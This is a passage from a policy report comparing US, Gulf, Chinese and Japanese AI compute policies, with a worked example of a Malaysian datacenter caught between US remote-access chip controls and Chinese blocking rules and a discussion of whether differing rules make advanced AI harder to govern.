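| Dangerous requests from users | Voluntary guidelines | Duty to block help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats |
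| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Duty to report, deadline undecided |
| Other penalties | None | Only for disobeying a government order |

Before punishing a company, the government would recommend a correction. It could issue an order only if the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason. Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), though the official outline gives no amount. That would be less than California's maximum and would be negligible for a company like OpenAI. An order might still work, because few large companies want to defy a government publicly.

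The panel suggested training compute as one possible test of whether a service is high-performance, so Japan may soon have its own training-compute threshold. A service would also need users in Japan to fall under the new duties, so a model that a company trained in Chiba but kept for internal use would probably not be covered. The panel left open whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises.

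### How far Japan can act alone

Japan can buy Nvidia's chips more easily than the Gulf states. As a close American ally, it was in the top tier of the abandoned Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule generally does not require a license for chips going there. But the remote-access control applies even to a Japanese company renting out chips in its own building in Japan.

Of the three levels of compute sovereignty (territory, operator and chip vendor), SoftBank's datacenters give Japan the first two. The Chiba project provides only the first, because a British company will run the site. Neither gives Japan a domestic chip vendor. The government has put more than a trillion yen into Rapidus, which hopes to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027, but Rapidus makes chips that other companies design. Japan would still need a competitive AI chip of its own and software for it that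 developers were willing to use.

Japan has more power further up the supply chain. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat silicon wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, and Japanese companies also make most of the photoresist for advanced chips. The Cabinet Office's draft plan treats equipment and materials as a source of "strategic indispensability", meaning that other countries should need Japan as much as it needs them. Japan used this power in July 2023, when it began requiring licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rules did not name China, but they closely matched American controls.

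Japan's leverage would be much harder to use against the United States. TSMC needs Japanese equipment and materials to make Nvidia's chips, so cutting off supplies would also cut off the chips that Noetra is waiting for. A threat against China is more believable, though Japanese suppliers would lose large sales there and Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths. Japan therefore gets more from its leverage by acting with the United States and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of equipment. It has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping. Japan can expect a say in any plan to limit or track AI chips at the factory, but it could not enforce such a plan alone.

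### The dispute over light rules

The government argues for light rules because Japan has few leading AI developers to regulate and wants more, and because it badly needs AI to make up for a shrinking workforce. Guidelines are also quicker to change than laws, and the ministries have revised their business guidelines several times since 2024. The American companies whose models Japan uses already have duties in California and Europe, so Japan gets some of the benefit of those rules without writing its own.

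One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to ignore AI governance just because the Act has no penalties, since the guidelines set the standards they should follow in practice. Japan also helped lead the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 to agree on voluntary principles for advanced AI.

The government's own panel admitted in its November outline that some AI providers had not cooperated with official inquiries, which is the best evidence against the voluntary approach. A voluntary system works best with companies that would have behaved well anyway, but inquiries matter most when a company has something to hide. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* adds that cyberattacks using AI are increasing. A guideline gives victims little protection if the developer chose not to follow it.

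The government also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Its AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, had about 30 staff in December 2025, when the government planned to double that number. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* lists planned spending of 1.1 billion yen on AI governance, compared with over 387.3 billion yen for the domestic model. Building a model costs more than regulating one, but the government could double its governance budget with less than 0.3% of what it is giving Noetra this year.

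In June 2026 seven members of the government's regulatory reform council recommended more than deregulation. They called for updating the rules according to risk, which could mean adding or strengthening some, and for enforcing them better. The Diet, Japan's parliament, took a similar approach to personal data in a law it passed in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated*, the law makes it easier to use data for AI development but lets the regulator impose surcharges on companies that profit from serious misuse.

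The case for light rules is fairly strong for a factory using AI to schedule maintenance, but much weaker for a model that can break into a company's network. The November outline broadly follows that distinction, although it covers AI services and not datacenters. If the government gets the 10 gigawatts it wants, it could require datacenter operators that take subsidies to keep records of their largest customers. This would be much easier to arrange before it pays for the buildings.

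## Where do these policies conflict, and where do they only differ?

Companies can obey most of the American, Gulf, Chinese and Japanese policies at the same time, though often with drawbacks. As of early December 2026, none of these governments appears to require a datacenter operator to do something that another forbids. China could quickly create such a conflict, because an April 2026 decree lets its justice ministry prohibit compliance with foreign measures that it finds unlawful.

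### Three kinds of difference

To tell a conflict from a mere difference, take one company and one activity, and ask what each government requires, forbids or allows. There are three possible results:

- a harmless difference, where obeying one government makes it no harder to obey the other;
- a costly overlap, where the company can obey both but must file extra reports, obtain a license or turn away business;
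- incompatible duties, where one government orders what the other forbids, so the company breaks a law whatever it does.

Two policies don't conflict when one only permits what the other restricts. The United States lets Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers while China holds the chips back, but no company breaks American law by not buying them. Losing a customer is normally just a commercial loss, and it becomes part of a real conflict only if another government forbids the company to drop that customer.

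| Policies | Result for a company under both |
|---|---|
| China's preference for domestic chips; Japan's subsidies for Nvidia clusters | Harmless difference, since each applies to datacenters at home |
| The UAE's exemption from chip licensing; the US remote-access control | Costly overlap: G42 can import chips freely but must watch whom it rents them to |
| Saudi Arabia's draft data embassy law; US chip controls | Costly overlap: one state's law would govern the data while BIS controlled the hardware |
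| California's incident reports; Japan's proposed ones | Costly overlap: one incident may need two reports |
| The US remote-access control; Chinese data law | Costly overlap: a Chinese developer must divide its work between countries |
| The US remote-access control; a Chinese order against obeying it | Incompatible duties, if China issues the order |

### A Malaysian datacenter with a Chinese customer

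Suppose a Malaysian company runs 2,000 Nvidia H200s in Johor and has rented 900 of them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, since the summer of 2026. At 15,832 TPP each, the 900 rented chips provide about 14.2 million TPP, above the American threshold of 12 million. The $480 million loan that bankers paused in November was for a similar arrangement.

The American rule applies directly to the Malaysian company, which must have its license by February 17, 2027. Applying by then is not enough, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad. The guide also says that a contract making the customer responsible for export compliance cannot replace a license. The civil fine can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. ByteDance doesn't break the American rules just by renting chips, but it might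 if it lied about who it was or what it was doing.

If ByteDance is the only Chinese customer, the operator could avoid needing the license by cutting ByteDance's allocation to 757 chips, which provide just under 12 million TPP. The license would also be unnecessary if ByteDance used the chips only to rank videos for TikTok, because the exclusion for recommender systems would apply. The operator's side would then have to give BIS the customer's name, the computing power supplied and evidence that ByteDance was using it for nothing else.

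Malaysia currently requires much less. Companies need no license to import AI chips, and datacenters don't have to reveal their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025, however, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised a law requiring datacenters to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He also wants to know each datacenter's location and the operators and large cloud companies behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

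Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that the disclosure duty will cover only GPUs subject to American export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to put the bill before parliament in 2027, so the American deadline will probably pass before Malaysia has a law. Johari's ministry says it will also collect information about customers but has not said exactly what operators must report.

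Electricity figures would be a poor substitute for a list of chips, because the same amount of power can support different amounts of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives a rated power of 700 watts for an H200 and 1,000 watts for a B200. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, one megawatt could therefore run about 1,430 H200s with a combined 22.6 million TPP, or 1,000 B200s with 36 million. Johari has not said whether operators will have to report which chip models they use.

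Chinese data law mainly affects ByteDance, which cannot freely send sensitive data to Johor. Since August 2026, companies that handle "important data" (data whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest) must also assess their security risks every year. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) says they should consider another assessment after a major change, such as a new kind of cross-border transfer or the start of AI training. ByteDance can avoid much of this by keeping important data in China and training in Johor on the rest. That is inconvenient, but it doesn't stop the operator from meeting its American duties.

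The last demand comes from Nvidia. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, citing the Financial Times, reports that foreign cloud providers must earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. Nvidia's sales staff stated the condition orally during the summer, and it covers future agreements anywhere in the world. Because there is no published text, it is hard to know what the percentage measures. The Straits Times describes a 49% cap on Chinese customers' share of services, while The Vanguard USA mentions 49% of new business.

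Measuring ByteDance's share by revenue instead of chips could put the operator in Johor over the limit. ByteDance rents 45% of the operator's chips, but if customers outside China rent only 550 of the other 1,100, ByteDance will provide 62% of the revenue at equal prices. Nvidia could then refuse to sell the operator more chips, even if BIS had licensed everything the operator was doing. Many Malaysian operators may be close to the limit, since people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of datacenter capacity serves the Chinese market.

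### Authority over foreign territory

A Malaysian operator faces a legal conflict only if Malaysia forbids what BIS requires. The Malaysian government is trying to help, even though BIS is regulating how a Malaysian company uses a building in Malaysia, which looks like a conflict over sovereignty. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari asked Washington to name the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament on December 1. He has also told operators to avoid seven companies that BIS blacklisted, two of them Malaysian.

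This cooperation isn't entirely voluntary, because BIS threatens to restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia also depends on the United States for basic facts about its own datacenters. Still, the operator can comply with both Malaysian and American law.

China's foreign ministry objected to the November rule as "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persists, but also asked for consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

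"Long-arm jurisdiction" is the target of Decree 835, the April 2026 regulation on foreign measures that reach beyond their own state's territory. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, goes through its articles:

- Under Article 6, the justice ministry decides whether a foreign measure is improper, considering international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, and the harm to China.
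- Under Article 13, it can order everyone in China not to comply.
- Under Article 8, China can list foreign organizations that promote or help to carry out the measure, then freeze their assets or bar them from trade and investment.
- Under Article 14, Chinese parties harmed by someone's compliance can sue for damages.

Suppose the justice ministry issued such an order against the remote-access rule. An operator that cut ByteDance from 900 chips to 757 would be carrying out a measure that China had prohibited. If it kept all 900 running without a license, it would violate the American rule.

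How much this would matter depends on what the operator has in China. A Malaysian company with no staff, assets or sales there could probably ignore the order, although China might still put it on the list. ByteDance could try to sue, but Jones Day says it is unclear how far the right to sue extends to defendants outside China. Nvidia and the large server makers would have a harder time because they do business in both countries.

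Decree 835 also asserts China's own jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. Where China and another state both claim authority, Article 4 provides for treaty negotiations, diplomacy or consultation between officials. Governments might settle a dispute over a particular datacenter that way, but the decree gives the operator no protection during the talks.

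### Disclosure of customers

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that the ownership checks in the American rule are awkward for many Malaysian operators because these operators have promised their customers confidentiality. Some operators may not know who is ultimately using the computing power, because they rent out only space and power and their tenants bring their own chips.

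A contract can solve the confidentiality problem if the customer agrees to disclosure. ByteDance is an easy case because the location of its headquarters is well known. A Singapore startup with obscure investors is a harder case, especially if it trains models for someone else.

Chinese law could hinder these checks. Decree 834, a companion regulation on supply chains, restricts collecting supply-chain information in China when doing so violates other Chinese laws. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) explains that this does not prohibit legitimate due diligence. Jones Day thinks this provision is aimed mainly at malicious collection, such as gathering data so that a foreign government can impose sanctions. A questionnaire about a Chinese company's owners, which an operator sends so that its supplier can satisfy BIS, closely resembles that example.

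A recent dispute with the European Union shows how China might act. The European Commission was investigating whether foreign subsidies had helped the Chinese retailer JD.com in its proposed takeover of Ceconomy, a German company. In August 2026 China's justice ministry found that the EU had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China. The ministry prohibited anyone from carrying out or assisting with the EU's measures, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

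If China did the same to BIS's ownership checks, a Chinese customer could not lawfully answer the operator's questions. BIS would then presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, and the seller would need a license to keep supplying the datacenter. Chinese companies could therefore lose access to the chips because of a measure meant to protect them from American scrutiny.

### The origin of the chips

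The operator could instead install Huawei's Ascend chips for ByteDance. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department said that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, because it presumed that their production had broken those controls. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reports that within about a week the department softened this to a warning about the risks of using them. China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who implemented the American guidance might be breaking Chinese law (Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*).

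An operator that uses Ascend chips therefore risks trouble with Washington, while one that publicly rejects them because of the guidance risks trouble with Beijing. But a careful Malaysian company can avoid both legal risks. Neither government requires it to buy Huawei's chips, and it can turn them down because of their price, their software or the long wait for delivery.

China's rules on chip origin apply to datacenters in China, so ByteDance can run Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and Nvidia chips in Johor without violating them, but it must adapt its software to both. American and Chinese restrictions both push ByteDance away from Nvidia chips, since the American rules limit those it can rent abroad and the Chinese rules limit those it can install at home. G42, which gave up Huawei to get American technology, faces the opposite pressure. A company that wanted to supply both markets would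 need two sets of hardware and engineers who understood each.

### The duties of model developers

The four governments also disagree about when a developer should have to do anything. For the United States the table uses California's law.

| Place | What triggers duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | Training above 10^26 operations | Report serious incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a risk plan |
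| China | Offering a public AI service in the mainland that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register |
| Japan | Developing, providing or using AI | Cooperate with the government, with no penalty for refusing |
| UAE | Nothing aimed at advanced models | Voluntary principles |

At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, ByteDance's 900 chips would take almost nine years to reach California's threshold. Any model ByteDance trained from scratch on them would therefore be outside that law, but the company would still have to register the model before launching it as a chatbot in China.

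Japan and the UAE are typical of countries without a leading AI developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined such countries' laws, guidelines and strategies as of July 30, 2026. It recorded the presence or absence of provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

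Schwab and colleagues also found that binding duties mostly apply to companies that buy or deploy AI, often because an older law already regulated those companies. A developer in Abu Dhabi or Tokyo therefore has few local duties to reconcile with its duties in California. The main problem with these differences is that a dangerous model may be subject to almost no rules, which is a serious gap but not a legal conflict.

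Where several sets of binding rules apply, the cost of complying depends on what a company has to change. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a developer can keep the same model everywhere and vary only its documents and disclosures, which costs little. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so developers that sign the code might adopt them worldwide. China's tests of a chatbot's answers could require a separate version or filter for the Chinese market. A developer can meet all of these requirements at once, but its duties would conflict if a foreign regulator demanded safety records that China had barred it from handing over.

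### Which conflicts are law today

Law firms have warned that companies could find it impossible to comply with both Chinese and foreign rules. Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security* (2026) describes some companies as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Such conflicts have already arisen outside computing. On May 2, 2026, China's commerce ministry prohibited compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies, using its 2021 blocking rules for the first time. Two weeks later, the justice ministry made its first finding under Decree 835, against an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The JD.com decision followed in August.

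China does not appear to have issued any such order against the remote-access rule, so the most serious conflict in the Malaysian example is still potential. The closest provision in current law is Article 15 of Decree 834, which lets Chinese authorities investigate foreign companies whose conduct affects supply chains. Mondaq warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could lead to an investigation. The Johor operator may therefore face some risk if it drops ByteDance now, but the decree does not clearly require it to keep ByteDance as a customer.

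An American license would remove the problem by letting the operator keep serving ByteDance without breaking the American rule. Nobody yet knows how readily BIS will grant these licenses. AnJie Broad advises companies renting compute abroad to agree in advance on how the supplier will help with licenses, when it may suspend service and how the customer can move its work. Such terms would let the operator reduce service without breaching its contract with ByteDance, but they could not override an order from either government.

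Beijing has good reasons not to issue the order. An operator that obeyed it could lose access to new Nvidia chips, and ByteDance would be left renting hardware that fell further behind each year. Most operators would probably choose their chip supplier over a Chinese customer. Threatening the order in negotiations is more useful to Beijing than issuing it, at least until Chinese factories can make enough chips for companies like ByteDance to manage without datacenters in Johor.

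## Do the differences make advanced AI harder to govern?

Differences between national compute policies probably make advanced AI harder to govern, mainly because China is building a chip supply that American rules cannot control. A more common fear is that developers will build wherever safety rules are weakest. No public evidence shows a developer moving a datacenter to escape an AI safety rule, or a government repealing one to attract a datacenter. But this is only weak evidence against the fear, because few countries have binding AI safety rules to escape or repeal.

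### Moving compute to escape the rules

A cluster that trains a model doesn't have to be near the model's users, so a developer that dislikes one country's rules could train in another. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training depends much less on location than inference does, and that some governments attract datacenters with subsidies, quick permits and permissive siting rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study, warns that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome regulation. Within the United States, developers already choose states that welcome them, a practice that Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "jurisdictional arbitrage" and credit for much of the speed of American construction.

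A developer usually can't avoid a safety rule by moving its computing cluster. California's law applies to the developer rather than the cluster, the European Union's AI Act covers models on the European market, and Japan's proposed duties would depend on having users in Japan. To avoid these rules, a developer would have to move the whole company or give up the customers. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if the regulations were too strict, but it stayed.

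Moving a leading AI developer out of the US would be very hard. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block such a move without asking Congress. Shipping the developer's chips abroad would count as an export, so the government could refuse permission, and emergency economic powers would let it freeze the developer's money and model weights. The developer would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* also rejects the idea that Europe could simply lure Anthropic away, because a leading developer is much more than a group of engineers who can work anywhere.

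This is a good reply to threats to leave, but it applies less to new clusters that American companies build abroad with US government approval, such as Stargate UAE. It also doesn't cover developers that were never American. An Abu Dhabi company with no customers in California or Europe, for example, may have almost no safety duties in the first place.

### Carnegie's model of a datacenter's value

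The Carnegie Endowment's financial model gives some idea of how much a safety rule would have to cost before a developer moved a datacenter to avoid it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt datacenter of Nvidia GB200 chips running for twelve years in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They estimated construction and equipment costs, running costs, taxes and revenue. They discounted future cash flows at about 6% a year, so that later earnings count for less, and added the business's estimated value at the end of the twelve years.

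The American datacenter is worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value it would lose if one assumption changed.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million (5.5%) |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State loses its typical tax incentives for datacenters | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
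| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |

Delay is expensive because a full datacenter of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at first. In the model, construction takes from 22 months in the UAE to 42 in Germany, with 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea. The UAE therefore ranks first, with a value about 3.5% above that of the United States, and Germany ranks last. The ranking is sensitive to construction times. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would overtake the UAE.

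The main ranking leaves out the war with Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider separately:

- In a short war, construction takes six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and insurance costs 0.5% of the capital investment each year. The Emirati datacenter is then worth about 1.7% less than the American one.
- In a prolonged war, the delay is a year, those building costs rise by 20% and insurance costs 1%. The UAE falls to sixth place, about 7.8% behind the United States.

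The model doesn't include safety rules, but its figures allow a rough comparison. If a developer avoided an American safety rule by building in a country where the datacenter would open a year later, the delay would cost it $550 million. At a 6% discount rate, the rule would have to cost about $66 million a year over twelve years to match that loss. California's maximum penalty is much smaller, at $1 million per violation. But a rule that kept a finished datacenter idle for a year while officials inspected it could cost enough to make building abroad worthwhile.

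The same figures are less reassuring about the UAE, where a datacenter opens slightly sooner than in the United States and the rules on AI models are voluntary. Before the war, a developer lost nothing by building there. In the short-war scenario, a US rule costing about $20 million a year would be enough to cancel the American advantage, if moving the datacenter let the developer avoid the rule.

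The model cannot show whether any developer has reasoned this way. It also leaves out Japan, China and Saudi Arabia, so it can't rank most of the countries whose policies differ most sharply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in their construction times outside the United States, and those times exclude early work on land and planning permission. The model assumes that a datacenter earns the same revenue everywhere, although a 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to its value, more than the UAE's lead. 100 megawatts is also no longer enough to train the most advanced AI models, which safety rules mostly target.

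### Have rules ever moved datacenters?

The closest statistical evidence is about privacy laws. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) studied 195 countries from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to rate how strictly each country's law limited sending personal data abroad, and checked many of the ratings by hand. They compared datacenter openings in countries that had adopted a law at least as strict as the EU's with openings in countries that had not yet.

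Countries with above-median GDP gained about 1.2 extra datacenters a year after adopting such a law, roughly 40% more than before. The estimate for all countries together was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and poorer countries showed no measurable gain. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no effect on cryptocurrency-mining datacenters, which do not use personal data. They also found no sign that nearby countries lost datacenters, though their test could not detect movement between distant regions such as Europe and the United States.

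The study shows that regulation can move datacenters when it sets conditions on their location, and that stricter privacy law did not generally drive them out. This does not mean that strict AI safety rules would attract datacenters. Limits on exporting data make it harder to compute abroad, so companies build at home, but a safety rule on local datacenters would push them to build abroad.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI comes closer to a safety rule. It told the Commerce Department to seek more information about foreign customers who trained large models on American clouds. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) finds no "documented wave of migrations" among Gulf customers. It describes some turning to Huawei's cloud in Riyadh when they couldn't risk a delay, but gives no figures. Saudi and Emirati data laws already favored local hosting, so some of these customers might have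 chosen Huawei anyway.

In a more recent case, OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Its main regulatory concern was copyright, which determines what material a company can train on, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, so it is uncertain whether these concerns explain the pause. In October, Microsoft withdrew from a £2 billion datacenter in Essex, reportedly because adequate power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s.

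### Do governments trade safety rules for datacenters?

A government could also weaken its rules before any developer threatened to leave. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Each government fears that its rivals will move faster, so all deregulate and end up less safe. Abiri thinks a country would be giving up lasting protection for a lead of only a few months, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, expect AI rules to remain largely fragmented and also warn of a race to the bottom.

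There is some evidence for the pressure that Abiri describes. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters justified it by citing competition with China. But that pressure comes from rivalry over who has the best models, and a government might feel it without wanting any foreign datacenters. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is also hard to reconcile with the fact that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where no federal law imposes safety duties on developers of advanced models.

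Competition for datacenters gives governments more reason to speed up grid connections than to weaken safety rules. If time matters as much as it does in Carnegie's model, faster connections will attract more investment than repealing a duty to report incidents would.

Britain is even offering faster grid connections in return for new duties. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) says the government's Data Centre Covenant, published on October 28, offers help with grid connections to "strategic" datacenters that meet five tests. The security test includes sharing information with the government and exceeding basic cybersecurity standards, and the other four cover energy costs, local communities, the environment, and jobs and suppliers. CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres* adds that some operators may be allowed to generate power on site. The government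 hasn't yet defined "strategic", and none of the five tests requires a developer to evaluate its models. Still, Britain is asking more of the companies that build datacenters even though it badly needs more of them. Japan's AI panel likewise proposed its first penalties for AI companies five days before the Japanese government announced its plans for 10 gigawatts.

Foreign governments may press a country to give up rules too. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI promised £31 billion of investment alongside the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that talks on the deal restarted in February, but that in late October the two governments still disagreed about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.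 If Britain gave way, it would clearly be trading rules for technology investment, though neither the tax nor the online safety rules are about the dangers of advanced AI.

Under a draft law on data embassies, Saudi Arabia would give up some legal authority over datacenters to attract them. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* notes that the country has not enacted the draft and has no law specifically on AI. It therefore has no binding AI safety rule that it could give up to attract datacenters.

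The clearest cases so far of a government relaxing its conditions on compute in return for investment or speed have been American. BIS cited Emirati investment of over $1 trillion as one reason for giving the UAE easier access to American technology, and Trump dropped Biden's security conditions for datacenters on federal land in order to build faster. These rules governed who gets chips and how well datacenters are protected, and neither required developers to test their models. They still matter for safety, because someone who steals a dangerous model's weights can ignore any promises its developer made. These decisions also suggest that the United States, which has the most compute, has been at least as willing to relax its conditions as the countries trying to catch up.

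### How much power does a host gain?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries with a lot of compute will have a substantial say in which safety tests developers must run and which uses of AI are allowed. A country that hosts a datacenter can inspect it, tax it or require its operator to work with local companies. They compare a large host, or a group of hosts, to the oil exporters of OPEC. Brookings also warns that hosts could gain leverage over the United States, since moving a large cluster would be slow and expensive.

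Anton Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, written in 2025, is much more skeptical. He argues that compute is useful to a country only if the country has a purpose for it, and identifies four at home:

- running sensitive or urgent AI services, such as those that manage a power grid;
- running all the AI that the country uses;
- training specialized models on confidential data;
- training frontier models, which also takes rare talent and has defeated almost everyone who tried to catch up.

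These purposes need different chips and different levels of security, so a government can't buy GPUs first and choose a purpose later. A country could also become an "AI oil state" that sells computing power to others. Leicht notes that a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. He thought the UAE could at best have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and eventually 5–10% of world supply. He expected the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together to reach only about 2%. Most other countries with ambitious plans were aiming for between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, which he considered too few to make them important suppliers but enough that they would need to find customers.

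Even the UAE's best case of 2 million H100-equivalents now looks optimistic. The 35,000 GB300s that the US government approved for G42 in November 2025 amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. American companies have more chips in the country, but they would need a great many to make up the difference.

Leicht is persuasive about bargaining power. A country with 1% of the world's compute cannot threaten to withhold it, and still needs new American chips every few years. His argument applies less to legal authority, because a government can inspect a datacenter on its territory however small its market share. But a developer can avoid a small host with strict rules more easily than a large one. If Leicht is right, a government that weakens its safety rules to win a mid-sized datacenter gets very little in return.

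### A separate Chinese supply

Critics of the export controls argue that restricting chips pushes China, and perhaps other countries, towards hardware outside American influence. BIS can attach conditions to an Nvidia chip or stop its sale, but it has much less influence over a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related argument about AI models. Most countries cannot train or host the best ones, so if their access is restricted and nobody offers a supervised alternative, their users will probably turn to informal channels or providers outside Western regulation.

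Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own chip industry and lax ones let the rival keep evading them, so the best policy lies somewhere in between. That point is hard to find in practice, and China's reluctance to accept H200s suggests that looser controls might not have stopped it from developing its own chip supply.

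The usual reply is that China's supply is still small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1–2% as many in 2026. By those estimates, China is falling further behind, and a rule that covered only American-designed chips would cover nearly all of the world's new AI chips.

But Chinese developers don't need to match American output to train one dangerous model, and American license conditions don't apply to China's new cluster of 100,000 domestic chips. Timing is also a problem. Some proposals would build meters into chips to count their calculations, so that inspectors could check a developer's claims. Ansari reports an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began now, the meters would be in wide use between about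 2032 and 2034. China reportedly wants at least 80% of the technology in its new state-backed datacenters to come from domestic suppliers well before then.

China's government could still easily apply a chip-based rule to its domestic chip supply, either by counting chips at SMIC's factories or by using the national platform that already monitors most of the country's AI compute. But a separate supply makes it harder for the United States to impose a rule on China, and so makes China's consent more important to any agreement.

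### The case for American concentration

Some researchers think the current concentration of compute helps governance. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has roughly a quarter. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so close supervision would burden very few people. He proposes that developers notify the government before such a run, describe their security and share their safety tests, and that operators report large datacenters and large foreign cloud jobs. Only developers that accepted oversight would be authorized to train potentially risky models.

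The United States could probably enforce this on most of the leading developers, and Redwood Research's argument about stopping them from leaving makes that more plausible. If compute were spread evenly across thirty countries, each would have to adopt similar rules and trust the others to apply them.

The legitimacy of such an arrangement is much more doubtful. Ansari writes that countries which import chips will resist systems that let the United States disable them remotely or lock them to a location. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off a reactor. Some countries already suspect that compute governance is a cover for "AI protectionism", and countries without advanced chips would have almost no influence over it. One proposal would require several governments to approve certain training runs,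 but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

A practical objection also applies even if one trusts American intentions. Concentration lets the United States govern advanced AI but doesn't require it to. Washington has used its control of chips mostly to limit China, while the main binding duties on American developers come from individual states. If a future administration decided against safety rules altogether, other countries would have few ways to compensate. Washington could also use its power against limits a developer sets on the use of its technology. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic faced threats of losing all its defense contracts after disputing the terms on which the Pentagon could use its technology.

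### National differences as experiments

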